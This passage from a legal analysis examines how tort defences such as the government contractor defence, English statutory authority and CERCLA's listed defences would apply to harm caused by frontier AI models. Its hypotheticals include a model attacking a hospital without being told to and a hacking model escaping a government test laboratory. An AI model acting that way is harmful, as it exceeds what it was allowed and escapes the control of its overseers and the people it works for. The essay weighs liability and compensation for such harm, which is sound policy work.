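*Boyle* fits language models badly. A helicopter manufacturer can show that a hatch matches a drawing, but developers can't yet specify a model's behaviour that precisely, because they train it on large amounts of data and then test what it does. A contract might require a certain score on a hacking test, but many different models could reach that score, and some would be more dangerous than others. If the model attacks a hospital without being told to, the developer will struggle to show that the model conformed to precise specifications.

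The defence is stronger when the government made a specific safety decision. For example, commercial models often refuse to help with cyberattacks, but a military customer might insist on a version that doesn't. The developer would still need to show that removing this safeguard caused the harm, and that it had disclosed the dangers it knew about. Adding an unchanged commercial model to a government catalogue, or renaming it for a military edition, would not be enough to establish the defence.

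When a programme involves intelligence work, the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and the court may dismiss a case that cannot proceed fairly without that evidence. A hospital with a valid legal claim could still be unable to prove how the model reached its systems.

### An order to a developer

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to agree to unrestricted military use. He threatened to either use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic or cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk" if it refused.

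Reports differ on what an order under the Defense Production Act would have required. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) describes a threat to make the company tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes a threat to use the existing software without the company's agreement. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that this difference matters, because whether the Act allows the order depends on what the government demands. He also argues that the statute's ambiguities help both sides.

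The difference would also affect liability. If an order made a developer supply its existing model for a use it had refused, section 707 would be a strong defence to claims over that use. The developer could also rely on the public-duty exception, at least in a state that follows section 24(b) of the Restatement (Third), because the law would have obliged it to take part. If the order made it remove a safeguard, the same arguments would cover harm that the safeguard would have prevented. They would not obviously cover harm from its commercial version, or a theft of the model that the developer's own poor security made possible.

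A developer acting under such an order deserves protection more than a contractor that volunteered. But its victims would be in a worse position than Hanford's. Section 707 could defeat their claim against the developer, while *Laird* and the discretionary-function exception would block most claims against the government. In wartime, another exception preserves the government's immunity for combat activities. It would be fairer to attach a federal indemnity or compensation scheme to the order, since the government's choice would have caused the harm. The government could not rely on Public Law 85-804 alone, because an indemnity pays a contractor's liability and section 707 may leave no liability to pay.

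### When the government tests the model

Federal testing would give victims few new rights. The closest precedent is *Varig Airlines* (1984), which the Tenth Circuit relied on in *Allen*. Two aircraft caught fire in flight, killing most of those on board. The plaintiffs said that the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the designs carelessly, missing flammable materials in one aircraft and a defective heater in the other. The agency only spot-checked manufacturers' work, and the Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function exception protected both that policy and the way inspectors carried it out.

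A federal AI testing office would make similar choices. It might have time to try 200 ways to get a model to help with a biological weapon and miss the one that an attacker later uses. Victims could not recover from the office by showing that it should have tried more. They would have a better claim, under *Berkovitz*, if the office's own rules required a particular test and staff approved the model without running it.

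The test itself could also cause harm. If a hacking model escaped from a government laboratory and damaged a hospital, the hospital would have to prove negligence, and the government would reply that the model's level of isolation was a policy choice. A private testing company would have no immunity of its own and could face strict liability for the same escape, unless it could show that the government had ordered the arrangements that let the model escape.

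## When does an Act of Parliament excuse the harm it authorises?

In English law, and in the Commonwealth countries that share it, the defence of statutory authority lets a company rely on what Parliament authorised, whereas an American contractor usually relies on what officials ordered. The defence covers only inevitable harm. It can defeat a claim under *Rylands* or in private nuisance, the tort that protects people's enjoyment of their land from things like smoke, noise and sewage.

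### Vibration, sparks and a blocked channel

*All the queen's horses* (Wilde, 2017) traces the defence to *R v Pease* (1832). The directors and enginemen of the Stockton and Darlington Railway were charged with public nuisance because their locomotives frightened horses on a nearby road. The court accepted their defence because the company's private Act expressly allowed steam locomotives.

In *Hammersmith and City Railway Co v Brand* (1869), the House of Lords applied similar reasoning to a claim for damages. Passing trains shook the Brands' house and reduced its value. An 1845 Act allowed railway companies to use locomotives, which could not run without causing vibration. The legislation provided compensation for damage from building a railway but, as Lord Colonsay pointed out, not for damage from using one, so the Brands bore the loss.

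Sparks from steam engines also started fires. One fire destroyed eight acres of woodland, and the owner recovered nothing. But in *Jones v Festiniog Railway Co* (1868), the railway company was liable because it had switched from horses to steam without getting its Act amended, so it had no authority to use locomotives. Mr Justice Blackburn, who had recently stated the rule in *Rylands*, applied it to the company. Wilde explains that most railways did have that authority, so people who lost crops or trees to sparks usually had to prove negligence.

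The defence never protected careless work. In *Geddis v Proprietors of Bann Reservoir* (1878), Blackburn, by then in the House of Lords, wrote that "no action will lie for doing that which the legislature has authorised", provided it is done without negligence. The reservoir company lost. It had flooded Geddis's land by sending water down a channel it had not kept clear, and Blackburn treated its failure to use its powers to prevent the damage as negligence.

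By 1902 the rule was familiar enough for a speaker in the House of Lords to cite it in a debate on new underground railways. The speaker was concerned about vibration from the Central London Railway, the same problem the Brands had suffered (Hansard, 1902).

### Burst mains and exploding gas

The vibration in *Brand* came from trains running normally, but a *Rylands* claim is usually about an accident that Parliament never wanted, such as a burst pipe. Companies could still rely on statutory authority, because the accident happened while they were doing what Parliament had allowed. The result depended on whether the Act imposed a duty or only gave a power, and on whether it contained a nuisance clause, which preserves the right to sue for nuisance.

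In *Green v Chelsea Waterworks Co* (1894), a water main burst without any carelessness by the company. The company had a statutory duty to maintain the supply, and the Court of Appeal held that it was not strictly liable for the flood.

In *Charing Cross Electricity Supply Co v Hydraulic Power Co* (1914), by contrast, the Court of Appeal held the hydraulic company liable without proof of negligence. The company pumped water at high pressure under London's streets to drive machinery, and some of its mains burst and damaged an electricity company's cables. It had a power to supply water but no duty to do so, and its Act contained a nuisance clause.

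*Dunne v North Western Gas Board* (1964) arose from explosions in Liverpool. A leaking water main had washed away the soil under a gas main, which then cracked. The gas board had a statutory duty to supply gas. Lord Justice Sellers held that it was not liable if, without negligence, it did what the statute required or anything "reasonably incidental to that requirement". The city council, which ran the water main, had only a statutory power, not a duty, but its legislation contained no clause preserving liability for nuisance, so it was not liable either.

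In *Department of Transport v North West Water Authority* (1983), another case about a burst main, the House of Lords approved a summary of these rules. It produces four combinations:

| | The Act has no nuisance clause | The Act has a nuisance clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to carry on the activity** | Liable only for negligence (*Green*) | Liable only for negligence |
| **Power to carry on the activity** | Liable only for negligence (the council in *Dunne*) | Liable even without negligence (*Charing Cross*) |

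English law therefore protects some companies that the American public-duty exception does not, because a company with a power but no duty can use the defence if its Act has no nuisance clause. A nuisance clause has little effect when the company has a duty.

Parliament can also impose a duty on a company and still make it pay for accidents. In the House of Lords' *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Bingham noted that section 209 of the Water Industry Act 1991 makes water companies strictly liable, with some exceptions. Someone whose home floods when a company's main bursts may not need to rely on *Rylands*.

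### The refinery at Milford Haven

The leading modern case is *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining Ltd* (1981). Gulf Oil obtained a private Act in 1965 for a refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Allen, who lived in a nearby village, complained of the refinery's smell, noise and vibration.

The Act let the company acquire land compulsorily for a refinery and build works such as jetties, but it did not expressly authorise the company to refine oil. The House of Lords still held, by four to one, that the company could use the defence. The majority held that authority to build the refinery implied authority to operate it, because they thought it absurd to suppose that Parliament had helped a company to build a refinery that it could not run.

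The House was deciding only whether the defence was available, so Allen's claim could continue. Lord Wilberforce said that Allen would have to prove there was a nuisance, and Gulf would then have to prove that it was impossible to build and run a refinery there without one. He stressed that this meant "any refinery", however carefully designed, placed and operated, and not just the one Gulf had built. If Gulf's refinery caused more nuisance than was inevitable, Allen could recover for the excess.

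Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible refinery on the site would have produced 50 decibels of noise at Allen's house and Gulf's produced 65. The Act would excuse the first 50 decibels, and she could sue over the rest.

Lord Keith dissented. He read the Act as giving the company powers to acquire land and build certain works, and he did not think those powers implied a right to harm the neighbours by refining oil. The Act gave the neighbours no compensation, which made it harder to believe that Parliament had meant to take away their right to sue. Wilde gives this reading some support, noting that the Act was largely confined to matters such as acquiring land and left most details of the plant to the ordinary planning system. Keith's reading also avoids the unfairness of letting Gulf keep its profits while the villagers bear some of the refinery's harm. But the majority had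 a good practical point that a power to take land for a refinery is of little use if any neighbour can shut the refinery down.

### How much must a company spend?

Almost any harm is avoidable at some price. In *Manchester Corporation v Farnworth* (1930), a case about a power station, Viscount Dunedin said that courts should consider the scientific knowledge of the time and whether a precaution was practical, including its cost. Lord Edmund-Davies took the stricter view in *Allen* that the company had to prove the nuisance "wholly unavoidable", whatever the expense.

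Suppose a railway company could have made its trains inaudible at one house by building a £300 million tunnel, or blocked most of the noise with a £200,000 barrier. On Edmund-Davies's view, none of the noise was inevitable, because the company could have built the tunnel. On Dunedin's view, the company did not have to build the tunnel but would probably be liable for the noise the barrier would have blocked.

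Wilde prefers Dunedin's version because a test that ignores cost could make useful projects unworkable. Dunedin's version also has better recent authority, since Lords Reed and Hodge quoted it in the UK Supreme Court's *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd (No 2)* (2024).

But if cost counts in deciding whether harm was inevitable, the defence removes most of what strict liability adds, because it excuses roughly the harm that remains after reasonable care. The claimant's main remaining advantage is that the company must prove inevitability. This would matter a great deal against an AI developer, which holds most of the evidence.

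Detailed scrutiny by Parliament doesn't make every later harm inevitable. The 2017 Act for HS2, the high-speed railway from London to Birmingham, incorporates the old power to use locomotives. The project's environmental statement ran to some 50,000 pages, and a House of Commons committee heard from about 1,600 petitioners. Wilde argues that particular neighbours could still suffer avoidable harm, for example if the company left out a short stretch of noise barrier.

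### Why a permit is not an Act of Parliament

Most companies today hold a permit from a regulator and have no Act of their own. The waste company Biffa ran a landfill site at Ware, in Hertfordshire, under a detailed permit from the Environment Agency. In July 2004 it began tipping waste that sorting centres had already stripped of recyclable material. This waste had more time to rot on the way and smelled worse. Residents complained within a week, and the problem continued on and off for five years. In 2007 Biffa was convicted on four charges of breaching its permit.

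*Barr & Ors v Biffa Waste Services Ltd* (2012) reached the Court of Appeal after the trial judge dismissed nuisance claims by 152 households. The households had chosen not to allege negligence or rely on breaches of Biffa's permit. The judge reasoned that nuisance law should keep in step with modern environmental regulation, so a company that complied with its permit and took care was using its land reasonably.

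The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lord Justice Carnwath said that nuisance law had existed alongside regulation since the nineteenth century. Regulation did not reduce the neighbours' rights unless a statute authorised the nuisance, expressly or by necessary implication. Biffa's permit did not authorise the smell, and it prohibited odours that seriously affected the surrounding area. Carnwath added that even if compliance were relevant, Biffa would have to prove that it had complied.

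The residents won, but each side had spent around £3 million, and Carnwath expected the selected claims to be worth no more than a few tens of thousands of pounds in total.

Planning permission has the same weakness. Estates Gazette reports a case in which farmers built pig houses in accordance with their planning permission. The Court of Appeal still held them liable in nuisance and upheld an order that stopped them keeping pigs there.

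In *Coventry v Lawrence*, a dispute over noise from a speedway stadium and a motocross track, the UK Supreme Court (2014) refused to treat planning permission for major developments as a special case. Some judges had thought it might be different because it could change the character of a whole neighbourhood. Lord Neuberger explained that planning permission only removes a restriction that planning law would otherwise impose. Planners consider many political and economic interests, and can assume that neighbours will still be able to enforce their own rights in court.

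Neuberger also thought it wrong in principle for a planning authority to take away those rights without compensation. He contrasted this with the Planning Act 2008, which bars some nuisance claims over projects that ministers have approved but provides compensation. Parliament has used a similar arrangement for aircraft noise.

Official approval can still affect a case in smaller ways. If planners allowed noise up to a certain level, a judge might use that level as a starting point for deciding how much noise is acceptable. The public benefit of an activity can also affect whether the court stops it or only awards damages. A court might therefore let a licensed AI developer keep offering a useful model but still make it pay for the harm.

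### Sewage in the Manchester Ship Canal

United Utilities, a private company with statutory duties, runs the sewers in north-west England. About 100 of its outfalls empty into the Manchester Ship Canal. When the system is full, it releases foul water into the canal, as designed. Better infrastructure and treatment could prevent this.

The canal's owner wanted to sue for nuisance and trespass. The lower courts held that the Water Industry Act 1991 ruled out such claims unless the owner alleged negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. In the judgment that quoted Dunedin's test, all seven Supreme Court justices disagreed.

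The UK Supreme Court treated the enjoyment of property and access to a court as fundamental rights. Parliament can remove them only by express words or necessary implication, which the Court called "a high hurdle". The 1991 Act did not meet that test. It gave regulators power to enforce a sewerage company's duties, but it also preserved claims that did not depend on a breach of the Act.

The justices reviewed more than a century of sewage cases, many about towns with a legal duty to provide drains. The statutes usually required the towns to do this without causing a nuisance. In 1870 Leeds argued that this was impossible. The court replied that it had to assume it was possible, because Parliament had legislated on that basis. This result was much better for neighbours than those in *Green* or *Dunne*, because Parliament had written the limit into the duty.

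Whether a statute provides compensation is further evidence of what Parliament intended. In *R v Darlington Local Board of Health* (1864), a local board diverted a stream without the consent of a miller who used it. The miller claimed compensation under the statute and lost, because the statute compensated people only for authorised harm. Blackburn explained that compensation replaced the right to sue. Since the board had acted without authority, the miller could still sue. If a statute provides no compensation, courts presume that Parliament left the right to sue in place. Clear enough wording can override that presumption, and in the Brands' case the court found that the statute authorised the harm even though no compensation was payable.

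The decision does not help someone whose real complaint is that the company should have built more sewers. That duty comes only from the statute, which leaves enforcement to regulators. A victim of an AI system could face a similar limit. If a statute required developers to publish safety reports and left enforcement to a regulator, she probably couldn't claim damages just because a report was missing. She could still sue over harm from the model itself if the ordinary law gave her a claim.

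### A narrower defence in Canada

Linden's *Legislative Authority as a Defense to Tort Liability* treated the statute as one of many factors that explained how courts decided these cases. Others included the severity of the damage and how easily the defendant could have avoided it. The Supreme Court of Canada later openly debated how far the defence should go.

In *Tock v St. John's Metropolitan Area Board* (1989), a sewer became blocked during heavy rain and flooded a family's basement in Newfoundland. The judges thought that *Rylands* did not apply but held the board liable in nuisance. They gave three different accounts of statutory authority:

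- Justice Wilson would have allowed the defence if the statute imposed a duty or specified how or where to do the work. A public body with a choice had to respect private rights when it made that choice.
- Justice La Forest doubted that inevitability was the right test. He asked whether it was reasonable to leave one household to bear the cost of a service that benefited everyone.
- Justice Sopinka kept the traditional test but made it strict. The public body had to show that avoiding the harm was practically impossible, and it could not succeed merely because the alternative cost more.

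The court adopted Sopinka's version in *Ryan v Victoria (City)* (1999). The front wheel of Ryan's motorcycle had caught in the gap beside a railway track that ran along a city street. The railway companies had complied with federal safety regulations, but these set only a minimum width for the gap, and theirs was wider. The danger therefore resulted from their own choice, and the court held them liable in both nuisance and negligence.

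Justice Major also held that complying with the regulations did not replace the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. He accepted that compliance would count for more if a statute specified exactly how to do the work, and for less if it left the company a choice.

### What would a statute licensing frontier models have to provide?

English courts might never apply *Rylands* to an AI model, because the rule concerns dangerous things that escape from one person's land and damage another's. It seldom helps claimants even in disputes between landowners. Lord Bingham observed in 2003 that few, if any, had won by relying on it alone in the previous 60 years. The scope of the statutory authority defence would matter more if a legislature made AI developers strictly liable and left the courts to work out the defences.

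Suppose an Act creates an AI licensing office and bans anyone from releasing a frontier model without the office's approval. The office approves a model, which then disables a city's water supply. The developer argues that Parliament authorised the release.

A court would first ask exactly what Parliament had authorised. An Act that lets officials issue licences, like the planning system, removes a ban without Parliament having considered the particular model or the harm it might do. Even an instruction to provide a public service may not be specific enough. In *Metropolitan Asylum District v Hill* (1881), legislation required a public body to provide hospitals for London's sick poor, but the House of Lords held that this did not authorise it to cause a nuisance with a smallpox hospital. The developer would have a much better argument if the Act required it to run a particular system for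 a particular purpose, such as cutting power to certain districts in an emergency.

The developer would also have to prove that the harm was inevitable even with all due care. On Wilberforce's approach, it would have to prove this for any model that could do what Parliament wanted, not just its own. If a rival's equally capable model had a safeguard that would have prevented the attack, the defence should fail.

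The developer could reply that some models will fail however careful everyone is, just as some water mains will burst. *Green* and *Dunne* partly support that argument, especially if the Act required the developer to keep the model running. Dunedin's reference to the scientific knowledge of the time could also help the developer, which is troubling because the less anyone knew about making models safe, the easier it would be to call an accident inevitable. The Canadian approach would limit this argument where the developer could have chosen to release a less capable model or wait until it understood the risks better.

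Finally, the court would check whether the Act provided compensation. If the Act barred claims but set up a fund for victims, it would resemble the arrangements for aircraft noise, and a court could more readily accept that Parliament had replaced the right to sue. If the Act provided no compensation, the court would presume that the city could still sue. A legislature would need clear words to remove that presumption. It could also avoid argument over whether the harm was inevitable by listing in the Act the kinds of harm it meant to excuse.

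## What defences does the hazardous-waste statute CERCLA allow?

A legislature that makes an industry strictly liable can list the defences in the same statute, so that courts don't have to guess what it meant to excuse. The US Congress did this in 1980 in the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), which governs who pays to clean up hazardous waste. Following safety rules is not one of the listed defences. Congress did exempt pollution that a federal permit allows, but only from liability under CERCLA, so other laws still apply.

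### Who pays for a waste site

Under CERCLA the government can clean up a dangerous site first and recover the money later. Section 107(a), printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes four groups liable:

- the site's present owners and operators
- anyone who owned or operated it when the waste arrived
- companies that arranged for someone to dispose of their waste there
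- transporters who chose the site

They owe the clean-up costs, and damages for harm to natural resources such as rivers and fish. Their liability is "subject only to" the defences in section 107(b).

Oil companies that had made aviation fuel during the Second World War raised 31 defences to liability under CERCLA, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1992). They argued that the government had controlled their work and issued a permit for disposing of the acid waste. The court recognised only the defences in the statute.

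### Three defences and the word "solely"

Section 107(b) excuses a defendant who proves that the pollution and the resulting damage were "caused solely by" one or more of these events:

- an act of God, meaning an exceptional natural event whose effects nobody could have prevented with due care or foresight
- an act of war, which the statute does not define
- the act or omission of a third party, if the defendant handled the substance with due care and took precautions against what third parties might foreseeably do

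The third party cannot be the defendant's employee or agent, or someone acting in connection with a contract with the defendant. Congress made an exception for contracts under a railroad's published tariff, so a company that ships chemicals by rail can still blame the railroad.

The word "solely" makes all three defences very narrow. If an earthquake splits a solvent tank that its owner had allowed to rust, the owner is still liable because the rust contributed to the leak. Existing cases suggest that even a Category 4 or 5 hurricane would not count as an act of God, according to the law firm Preti Flaherty's *Hurricanes & Superfund*. Another firm, Hollingsworth LLP (2020), reports that the third-party defence had rarely succeeded, and that the other two had never succeeded before a ruling on the September 11 attacks.

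### The developer who knew about the waste

The Second Circuit's *State of New York v. Shore Realty Corp* (1985) shows how little the third-party defence helps a company that could foresee the danger. Donald LeoGrande set up Shore Realty to buy a small peninsula at Glenwood Landing, New York, and build condominiums there. Tenants were illegally storing about 700,000 gallons of hazardous chemicals on the site. A consultant warned LeoGrande that the waste would be a "potential time bomb" if the tenants left it behind, and estimated that clean-up and monitoring would cost between $650,000 and more than $1 million.

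LeoGrande asked the state to waive the company's liability as the new owner. The state refused, and he bought the land anyway in October 1983. By the time he evicted the tenants in January, they had added nearly 90,000 gallons.

Shore argued that it had not caused the pollution. The judges replied that a present owner is liable whether or not it caused the pollution. The House of Representatives had passed a version limited to people who "caused or contributed to" a release, but the final Act dropped that condition. Adding it back would have made the listed defences pointless, since each already concerns causation. It would also have let owners escape liability by selling a site after the dumping stopped.

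The third-party defence failed too. Many of the tenants' acts came before Shore owned the land, and the judges thought the defence covered only events during the defendant's ownership. In the last three months, when Shore did own the land, it knew what the tenants were doing and could have foreseen that they would continue. The tenants were therefore not the sole cause, and Shore had not taken precautions against their acts.

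CERCLA also left state law in place. Under CERCLA, New York could recover its costs but could not obtain an order to remove the waste. The judges upheld such an order under the state's public nuisance law, which also did not require proof of fault.

### Permits and pesticides

Congress dealt separately with pollution that other federal laws already regulated. Section 107(j) exempts a "federally permitted release" from CERCLA liability, and section 101(10) lists eleven kinds. They include discharges into water under a Clean Water Act permit and releases of nuclear material that comply with a binding licence or regulation. The companies at Hanford had no such licence or regulation in the 1940s.

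Holding a permit is often not enough. A permit for a hazardous-waste site must name the substances and limit or otherwise control them. One of the Clean Water Act categories covers discharges only if officials reviewed the circumstances behind them and put those circumstances on the public record. But an air emission need only be "subject to" a permit or control regulation. The law firm Benesch argues that another of the water categories covers even some discharges that violate a permit.

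Suppose a factory pours a permitted amount of solvent into a river, and a town downstream spends $2 million removing it from its drinking water. Under the exemption, the town can't recover the money through CERCLA, and the factory doesn't have to report the release under that Act, as EPA's *Scope of federally permitted release exemption* explains. But section 107(j) preserves all other state and federal claims, including those at common law, so the town could still sue in nuisance.

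Section 107(i) exempts the application of federally registered pesticides from CERCLA liability, but it too preserves claims under other law. A case like the Langans', over spray that drifted onto organic vegetables, could therefore go ahead. However, the federal pesticide statute might separately preempt some state claims.

### Who has to separate permitted from unpermitted pollution?

A company with a permit may also pollute in ways the permit does not cover, as happened at a factory beside New Bedford Harbor in Massachusetts. Its later owners, Belleville and then Aerovox, had a permit for some PCB discharges. But in the 1950s and 1960s workers had dumped defective capacitors, electrical parts containing PCBs, on the mud flats beside the plant. The capacitors had rusted through, and there was evidence that they were still leaking.

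In *In Re Acushnet River & New Bedford Harbor* (1989), Aerovox asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts to dismiss the claims for damage to natural resources, arguing that its releases were permitted. Judge Young refused. He ruled that the federal and state governments would have to prove that unpermitted releases contributed to the damage. Aerovox would then have to prove which of its releases were permitted and how much of the damage those releases caused. If it could not divide the damage, it would be liable for all of it.

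Suppose the damage came to $100 million and permitted discharges caused 70% of it. A company that could prove this would owe $30 million under CERCLA, and the governments would have to seek the rest under other laws. A company whose records were too poor to prove it would owe the full $100 million, unless its unpermitted releases were too small to count as a contributing factor.

Young gave several reasons for putting the burden on the company. Defendants who jointly caused a harm normally have to prove how to divide it, and anyone who relies on an exception normally has to prove that it applies. If the burden were not on the company, each victim would have to prove that no relevant permit existed. He called the ruling a "tentative working hypothesis" until trial, so it is persuasive reasoning and not a settled rule. By 1998 the clean-up plan covered 170 acres and was expected to cost $120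 million, according to EPA (1998).

Belleville also argued that Massachusetts had licensed or authorised its conduct. Young rejected this defence to the natural-resource claim, unless Belleville meant that the state had issued one of the permits CERCLA lists. He left the question open for clean-up costs because courts disagreed about whether "subject only to" rules out defences based on fairness. Some courts had allowed such defences, and one academic article argued that Congress mainly wanted to stop defendants from pleading that they had been careful.

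### Where following the rules still counts

Compliance can reduce what a company owes even though it is not a defence. For most facilities, CERCLA limits damages for natural resources to $50 million per release but sets no limit on clean-up costs. A company loses this cap if the release was mainly caused by a breach of safety rules and the company knew of the breach. Suppose a spill costs $20 million to clean up and does $90 million of damage to a fishery. A company that followed the rules pays $70 million, while one that knowingly broke them and so caused the spill pays $110 million.

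A permit can also remove all liability for natural-resource damage if three conditions are met. An environmental impact statement or similar study must have specifically identified the loss as irreversible, the decision to grant the permit must have authorised that loss, and the project must have complied with its permit. This defence is similar to statutory authority in English law, but it leaves less to dispute because the loss must be identified in advance.

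The 1980 Act even let owners of licensed waste sites transfer their liability to a public fund if they had followed the rules and closed the site properly, and up to five years of monitoring showed no substantial likelihood of a leak. Congress later repealed the fund.

### Wartime fuel and the September 11 dust

The oil companies whose 31 defences failed had made high-octane fuel for military aircraft. National production of the fuel rose from about 40,000 barrels a day in December 1941 to 514,000 in 1945, and making it used huge amounts of sulphuric acid. The companies paid Eli McColl to take acid waste, which he dumped in pits at Fullerton, California. About 100,000 cubic yards of it remained after the war, and the clean-up eventually cost nearly $100 million.

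In *United States of America v. Shell Oil Company* (2002), the Ninth Circuit rejected the oil companies' argument that the government's control of wartime fuel production was an act of war. The government could have seized the refineries, but it had relied almost entirely on contracts that the companies had sought and profited from. Earlier cases had applied "act of war" to actions taken without anyone's agreement, such as seizing an enemy ship.

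The judges added that the war was not the sole cause of the pollution. The companies had other ways to dispose of the acid, and the government never ordered them to dump it. The companies had also dumped waste from other products at the site, but this is weaker evidence against them because much of that waste came from reusing acid left over from the aviation fuel.

The companies had some grounds for complaint, because the government had refused to provide materials for new plants to reprocess the acid, and a shortage of railroad tank cars made it hard to send the acid elsewhere. The trial judge had made the government pay for the entire clean-up because he regarded it as a cost of the war. The Ninth Circuit upheld that result only for waste from a government-owned chemical, about 5.5% of the total. It reversed the rest because the government had neither owned the other waste nor controlled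 its disposal.

The act-of-war defence succeeded in the Second Circuit's *In re September 11 Litigation* (2014). A property developer was turning a Manhattan office building into a hotel when officials warned that it might contain dust from the World Trade Center, including asbestos, lead and mercury. The developer paid for the clean-up and sued the owner and tenants of the Trade Center and the airlines whose planes had hit it.

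The judges held that the attacks were an act of war although no state had carried them out. The President and Congress had treated them as one, and the attackers had taken all control of the planes and buildings from the defendants. The developer argued that the dust would have been less toxic if the owners had acted differently. The judges replied that the attacks had overwhelmed every other cause, just as a tornado is the sole cause of the debris it scatters even if the owner of a wrecked building had never removed the asbestos.

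This reading of "solely" is more generous than the one in *Shell*. A stricter reading would almost never allow the defence, since some earlier human choice contributes to almost any release. The cases differ in how much choice the defendants had when the pollution happened. The oil companies decided where to send their waste, whereas the airlines and building owners could do nothing. The Second Circuit deliberately left open whether any other terrorist attack would qualify.

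### The government pays after all

The oil companies did better when they relied on their contracts. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Shell U.S.A. Inc. v. United States* (2023) describes how the government had accepted certain costs in return for low profit margins. In one clause, it promised to pay any "new or additional taxes, fees, or charges" that the law imposed because of the fuel production. In 2014 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals over federal contracts, held that this clause covered CERCLA costs, although Congress passed CERCLA almost 40 years after the parties signed.

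The companies won $99.5 million from the government in 2017, a second award in 2020 and $60.7 million in 2023. The last award included about $51 million to reimburse the companies for money they had just paid the government, which had sued them for it for decades. The government appealed, but the parties then agreed to end the case (*Shell USA, Inc. v. United States*, Federal Circuit, 2023).

CERCLA allows this kind of agreement. A company cannot transfer its liability by contract, but someone else can promise to cover the cost. California could therefore recover its costs from the companies whether or not they won their contract case. If the act-of-war defence had succeeded, the state would have lost its CERCLA claim against them.

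### Should water utilities be exempt?

CERCLA is now causing a similar argument over PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in products such as firefighting foam. The Environmental Protection Agency designated two of them, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances in April 2024, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld that decision in 2026. Westerling writes in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's Hazardous Substance Designation For PFOA, PFOS* that the ruling leaves water utilities' worries about liability unresolved.

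Water utilities want Congress to exempt them from CERCLA liability for PFAS because they receive these chemicals from others rather than make them. Removing PFAS from drinking water leaves contaminated filters, and a utility that sends these to a landfill could be liable for arranging their disposal. Existing rules offer only partial protection. The permitted-release exemption might cover what a sewage plant discharges into a river, but not necessarily what it sends elsewhere. The third-party defence is doubtful where the PFAS came from a factory that pays the utility to take its waste water.

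The case for an exemption resembles the railroads' argument about dangerous cargo. A utility can't easily stop supplying water, and its customers would end up paying for any liability. But it chooses where to send its filters and sludge, and a blanket exemption would remove a reason to choose carefully. It would also leave taxpayers or neighbouring landowners with more of the cost. Limiting the exemption to utilities that follow the disposal rules would deal with most of this problem.

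Public money is another option. A House bill would provide $2 billion a year for contaminant removal and water infrastructure (Lawrence, 2026, *$10B for PFAS removal proposed in bipartisan House bill*). Like an indemnity, a subsidy can help a utility without taking away anyone's claim.

### Rewriting the rules for frontier AI

A legislature could adapt several of CERCLA's rules for frontier developers. The dollar amounts in this table are invented.

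| CERCLA rule | Possible AI version | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability "subject only to" listed defences | A developer pays for harm its model causes, subject only to the defences in this Act. | Proof of care, a licence or a military contract would not defeat the claim. |
| Act of God | The developer is not liable if an exceptional natural disaster was the sole cause. | An unprecedented earthquake might qualify, but an ordinary power cut would not. |
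| Act of war | The developer is not liable if a military attack took away its control of the model and was the sole cause. | Bombing a data centre might qualify. Supplying a model under a wartime contract would not. |
| Cap that depends on compliance | Liability stops at $500 million unless a known safety violation was the main cause. | On an $800 million loss, a compliant developer pays $500 million and a violator pays everything. |
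| Protection for emergency helpers | Anyone who helps contain a model under official direction is liable only for negligence. | A security company that shuts down infected computers is protected, but the model's developer is not. |
| Transfer to a public fund | A fund takes over liability after the developer withdraws a model and five years pass safely. | This cannot work if people still have copies of the weights. |

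The third-party defence would need the most care, because people may cause much of the worst harm by misusing a model. If a statute copied CERCLA's words, a developer probably couldn't use the defence for harm caused by its customers, because they have a contract with it. The developer could use the defence against harm caused by a thief, who has no such contract, but only if it proved that it had guarded the model properly and that the thief was the sole cause of the harm.

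That last condition is hard to apply to AI developers. If building a dangerous capability always counts as a contributing cause, the defence can never succeed, but if it never counts, a developer with reasonable security would escape liability for almost any theft, however dangerous the model. A legislature could instead deny the defence only when the developer's own tests had revealed the risk of that particular misuse. A developer that released the model anyway would be in much the same position as LeoGrande.

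Theft by a foreign government raises a similar problem under the act-of-war defence. The Second Circuit relied on the scale of the September 11 attacks and the military response to them, and ordinary spying involves neither. An AI liability statute should expressly exclude such theft from the defence, because foreign governments have reason to steal frontier models.

### What a "permitted release" of a model would have to specify

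The word "release" means different things in the two fields. Under CERCLA it means that a substance escapes into the environment, while AI developers use it for making a model available. A permit that merely allowed a launch would resemble a permit to open a factory. To match CERCLA's stricter categories, it would have to specify:

- the exact version of the model and its safeguards
- who may use it, and whether they use it through the developer's own service or download the weights
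- the dangerous capability it covers, the highest level allowed and the test that measures it
- the kinds of harm that officials considered and accepted
- how the developer must monitor use and report problems
- what ends the permission, such as further training or the discovery of a way around the safeguards

Suppose a permit lets a developer offer approved security companies a model that finds software flaws, through a service the developer monitors. One of these companies uses the model to attack a hospital and causes $100 million of damage. If officials had considered that risk and the developer had complied with the permit, the exemption would remove strict liability under the AI statute. The hospital could still sue for negligence. The exemption would not apply if the attacker was not an approved customer or if an employee had leaked the weights.

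An attack could also involve both permitted and unpermitted conduct. The customer might find the flaw with the approved version and then write the attack with an update that officials had never seen. Under Judge Young's approach, the developer would have to separate the damage caused by the permitted conduct from the rest, or pay for all of it. That seems fair, since the developer has the usage records. It would also be severe, because nobody can divide the damage from a single attack the way a chemist might divide pollution between two pipes. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to keep unapproved versions away from customers.

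The pesticide exemption would be much riskier to copy. It refers only to the application of a registered product and does not expressly require the user to follow the label. An AI version could exempt any use of a registered model, including uses that its permit prohibits.

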